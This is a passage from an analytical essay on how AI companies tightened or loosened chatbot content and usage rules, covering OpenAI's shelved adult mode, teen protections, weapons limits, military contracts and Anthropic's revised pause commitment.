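In 2021, OpenAI banned content meant to cause sexual excitement, and ChatGPT later refused to write it. In May 2024, OpenAI wrote in its first Model Spec that it was exploring whether to allow such content in age-appropriate settings. The February 2025 version still barred erotica by default, with exceptions for scientific, historical, journalistic and creative contexts.

xAI moved faster. In July 2025 it gave Grok an animated companion who flirted and undressed, and in August it added the "Spicy" mode to its image generator. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that same month that OpenAI could do things to "juice growth" that conflicted with its long-term goals. He was proud that it had not added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. "But sometimes we do get tempted,"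 he added.

On 14 October 2025 Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He said OpenAI had heavily restricted the chatbot to protect people with mental health problems, which made it less useful and enjoyable for everyone else. The company, he said, could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" (Ekpotu, 2026, *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Yet Again*). The announcement surprised Altman's staff. It came hours after OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts on well-being and AI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays an investigation by the *Wall Street Journal*.

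Critics included the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the investor Mark Cuban. Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep children out and predicted that parents would stop their children from using ChatGPT. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to R-rated films. Fortune (2025) reported that he told critics erotica was only one example of greater freedom for adults.

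The plan depended on knowing which users were adults, so OpenAI built a system that estimates age from how a person uses ChatGPT. If the system was unsure, it would treat the user as under 18 and let adults prove their age. A stricter threshold would misclassify fewer minors as adults, but more adults as minors. At one point the system misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so at that rate it would have misclassified about 12 million of them.

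OpenAI missed the December date after Altman declared a "code red" and moved staff to improving the chatbot's intelligence and personality. He was responding to Google, whose newest model was winning users from ChatGPT. Competition therefore delayed the loosening, because OpenAI gave other engineering work priority.

OpenAI had already told its well-being council that it meant to go ahead with adult mode when it briefed the members in January 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that all eight objected. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent and that minors would gain access. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after growing attached to ChatGPT, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Employees' worries included compulsive use and a drift towards ever more extreme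 material. The company planned to allow only text, which a spokesperson described as smut rather than pornography.

The engineering was also harder than OpenAI had expected. It had trained its models for years to avoid sexual content, and now had to train them to write about sex without describing anything illegal. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), models trained on sexual text also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. A firm therefore cannot simply turn off a restriction built into a model by training, which makes such a restriction somewhat more durable than a clause in a contract.

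OpenAI postponed the mode again in early March, saying that other work mattered to more users but that the mode was still coming. About three weeks later it shelved the plan indefinitely, wanting long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decided anything. Some investors had asked why it would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". They were alarmed by the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution*. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report, adds that the company was dropping side projects to protect its lead.

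Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) noted that in September 2026 the adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still refused explicit requests. Davidson and colleagues found no specific ban on sexually explicit material in OpenAI's terms of November 2025, so the company's contract had become less restrictive than its chatbot.

Competition best explains why OpenAI tried to loosen this rule. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman expected erotica to increase growth and revenue, and xAI had shown that a large firm could sell it. But OpenAI's investors expected a small gain and a large cost. In the two-firm example, a firm in that position keeps its restriction whatever its rival does. Part of the cost was legal, since OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. An expert quoted by Axios predicted that smaller, less corporate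 companies would serve the market instead.

The law now restricts fake nudes of real people, which OpenAI and most of its rivals had already prohibited voluntarily. xAI tightened its limits in January 2026 under pressure from regulators and Apple. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. European lawmakers added the ban, which applies to all firms, in response to xAI's lax limits on Grok. Firms may still generate lawful erotica about invented adults.

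### Self-harm and minors

The early rules on self-harm were simple. OpenAI banned content that promoted it, and its models were supposed to decline requests for such content. Its terms also required users to be at least 13. Few firms had separate rules for how a chatbot should talk to a teenager.

Meta did have such rules, but they were loose. In August 2025, Reuters revealed more than 200 pages of guidelines that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved. Besides letting chatbots flirt with children, the guidelines allowed them to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to produce false stories about public figures if they labelled the stories as untrue. Meta told Reuters that it had removed the passages about children but had not revised others that the reporters asked about.

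Competition is the most likely reason for the loose rules. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Mark Zuckerberg pushed staff to loosen the chatbots' limits to make them more engaging, because he did not want to miss another trend as he had missed Snapchat and TikTok. Meta disputed that account. Legal and political pressure better explains Meta's retreat. Within two weeks of the Reuters report, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would answer for knowingly harming children. In January 2026, shortly before a trial in New Mexico over children's safety on its platforms, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters.

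OpenAI kept tightening its rules after it introduced parental controls following the Raine family's lawsuit. In December 2025 it added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec (Curry, 2025, *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*). On 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, in which it tries to enrol all young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*).

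The teen version has stricter limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities, and sexual or graphic content. It must not suggest that it has feelings for the user, and it guides students towards an answer instead of supplying one. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) argues that the launch amounts to an admission that OpenAI knows how to make ChatGPT less harmful and chooses not to do so for adults. The argument is fair for features that mainly keep people talking, such as professed affection, but weaker for content restrictions. An adult may have a good reason to read about eating disorders or write a violent scene, and OpenAI would face the old complaints about over-refusal if it applied the rules for 13-year-olds to everyone.

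Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, tested the new version and called it an "unacceptable risk". It found failures in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). OpenAI had led parents to expect that the chatbot would alert them if a child was in trouble, and would not act like a friend or simply do the child's homework. Robbie Torney, who runs the group's AI programmes, told Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that on all three counts it "isn't actually acting that differently than the previous version". The group campaigns for stricter laws but does not habitually oppose OpenAI; in January the two jointly proposed a Californian ballot measure on children and chatbots. If the tests are right, OpenAI tightened the chatbot's restrictions much less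 than it had promised.

Some of these safeguards are no longer voluntary. California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots on 13 October 2025, the day before Altman announced the adult mode. An operator must have a suicide-prevention procedure and must tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable steps to avoid showing sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The same day, the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred minors from many companion chatbots.

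| Restriction that firms first adopted voluntarily | Where and when it became law | What firms may still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts | New York, November 2025; California, January 2026 | Much of what the chatbot says about the subject |
| No sexually explicit images for known minors | California, January 2026 | Erotica for adults |
| No tools for making sexual images of real people without consent | European Union, December 2026 | Sexual content about invented adults |

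OpenAI's rules for teenagers go well beyond what the law requires. No statute, for example, obliges a chatbot to withhold homework answers. Lawsuits and the prospect of further laws best explain the difference. State officials have also influenced firms without suing them. OpenAI took advice from the attorneys general of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Utah, a Republican, for *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), a set of proposals against the sexual exploitation of children. The parties do not agree to the same extent about hate speech or misinformation, so a firm that tightens its rules on those subjects offends one of them.

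The ban on child sexual abuse material is the only rule that no major developer has ever proposed to relax, and no firm could win respectable customers by dropping it. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes a tool for detecting such material that the company released in November 2026.

### Weapons

Few firms' policies mentioned weapons at first. OpenAI's 2021 list had a category for violence but none for weapons, and only seven of the 30 policies that Klyman read in 2024 named them. OpenAI had added a ban on developing weapons by 2023, and its *Our commitment to community safety* still lists weapons development as a prohibited use, along with threats, terrorism and violence.

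The rules have since tightened, first for weapons of mass destruction. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model would be useful to a novice. Its September 2025 policy, which relaxed the rule on politics, explicitly named these weapons and powerful explosives. The firm was restricting what it considered dangerous and dropping restrictions it had come to see as a nuisance. No law required either change, so conviction is the best explanation for the tighter rule. The models had also changed, and a chatbot's answers about nerve gas are dangerous only if it knows enough chemistry.

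On 30 October 2026 OpenAI extended its limits to ordinary weapons and to history. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, sets out the changes, which were to take effect over the following weeks:

- Teenagers will not get practical information about weapons or security systems, even if the question looks harmless and nothing suggests violent intent.
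- Users of any age will get less detail about past mass attacks and attackers. ChatGPT will not reconstruct an attack, explain how the attacker got the weapons or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did.
- ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may suspend the account if this happens several times.

People can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to recognise warning signs. But OpenAI wrote that the limits on past attacks "apply regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", and that they cover details available elsewhere online. A historian therefore gets the same answer as a would-be attacker, probably because an attacker can easily pose as a historian. This is in tension with the intellectual freedom that OpenAI had promised in February 2025, and with the Spec it had published the day before, in which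 it asked the model to work out what people really want. Honest users lose little while books and news archives hold the same facts, but attackers can find them there too, so the benefit may also be small.

Law explains this change better than competition does, since a firm gains no customers by refusing to discuss history. Lawsuits by widows and victims after a shooting are expensive, and OpenAI was already defending one over the attack at Florida State University. It had also faced anger in Canada, where it acknowledged after the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that it had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police. It now reports users to the police more readily, and made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention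 Push* (2026) presents the new limits as part of the same effort to prevent violence.

### Military use

Bans on military work restrict who may use a model, and for what purpose, more than they restrict what it may write. They belong here because they were among the clearest voluntary rules of 2023, and firms abandoned them faster than any others.

OpenAI's 2023 usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "military and warfare" as an example. The company removed those words when it rewrote the policy on 10 January 2024, but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or injure people. OpenAI said it wanted clearer, more general principles, and that the old wording had left it unclear whether useful projects were allowed, such as work with the Pentagon's research agency on securing software. In December 2024 it agreed to help Anduril, an arms manufacturer,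 defend American forces against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

OpenAI's rivals also loosened their restrictions on military use. Meta's licence for Llama forbade it, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition. By July 2025 Anthropic, Google and xAI each had a Pentagon contract the same size as OpenAI's.

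Anthropic kept two limits, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When it refused to drop them in February 2026, the government stopped using its models and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said its agreement ruled out much the same uses, but it agreed to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, which Anthropic had refused to do.

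This is the best support in the AI industry for Harris's claim that a less responsible rival fills the gap, although OpenAI would dispute being called less responsible. Competition puts more pressure on a firm when one customer is so large. A chatbot's maker loses perhaps $20 a month when a person who wants an erotic story subscribes elsewhere, but the Pentagon can withdraw hundreds of millions of dollars and discourage other customers. Politics mattered too, since the customer was also the government. Commercial and political pressure together explain the loosening of military rules better than a change in the firms' beliefs, because several firms with different founders and histories reached nearly the same position in about two years.

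### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic also weakened a different kind of promise in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, dealt with catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon. Anthropic had promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. Under the new version, it would consider a delay only if it was leading AI development and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

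Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also pointed out that governments had not adopted the rules it had hoped for. By the firm's own account, therefore, competition is the best explanation.

Yet Anthropic kept its classifiers and its usage policy against helping people with biological weapons. These hurt its business far less than a pause would. A classifier turns away a few customers the company doesn't want, whereas a pause would hold back every product it sells and might end its place among the leading firms.

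A pause in training also achieves less if other firms don't join in. If Anthropic stops training and its rivals continue, the dangerous model may still appear a few months later, from a firm that Anthropic trusts less. By contrast, when Claude refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, it avoids helping that user whatever other firms do. A company that sincerely fears catastrophe can therefore talk itself out of a promise to pause, but will find it harder to use the same argument to stop refusing such requests.

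The two kinds of promise also differ in who notices when a firm breaks them. Anyone can ask a chatbot a forbidden question and publish the answer. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model in training has crossed a danger threshold, particularly if the firm defines the threshold and runs the tests. A firm can also restore a content rule after a scandal, as Meta did with its rules on children, but a firm that breaks a promise about catastrophic risk might not discover its mistake until a catastrophe happens.
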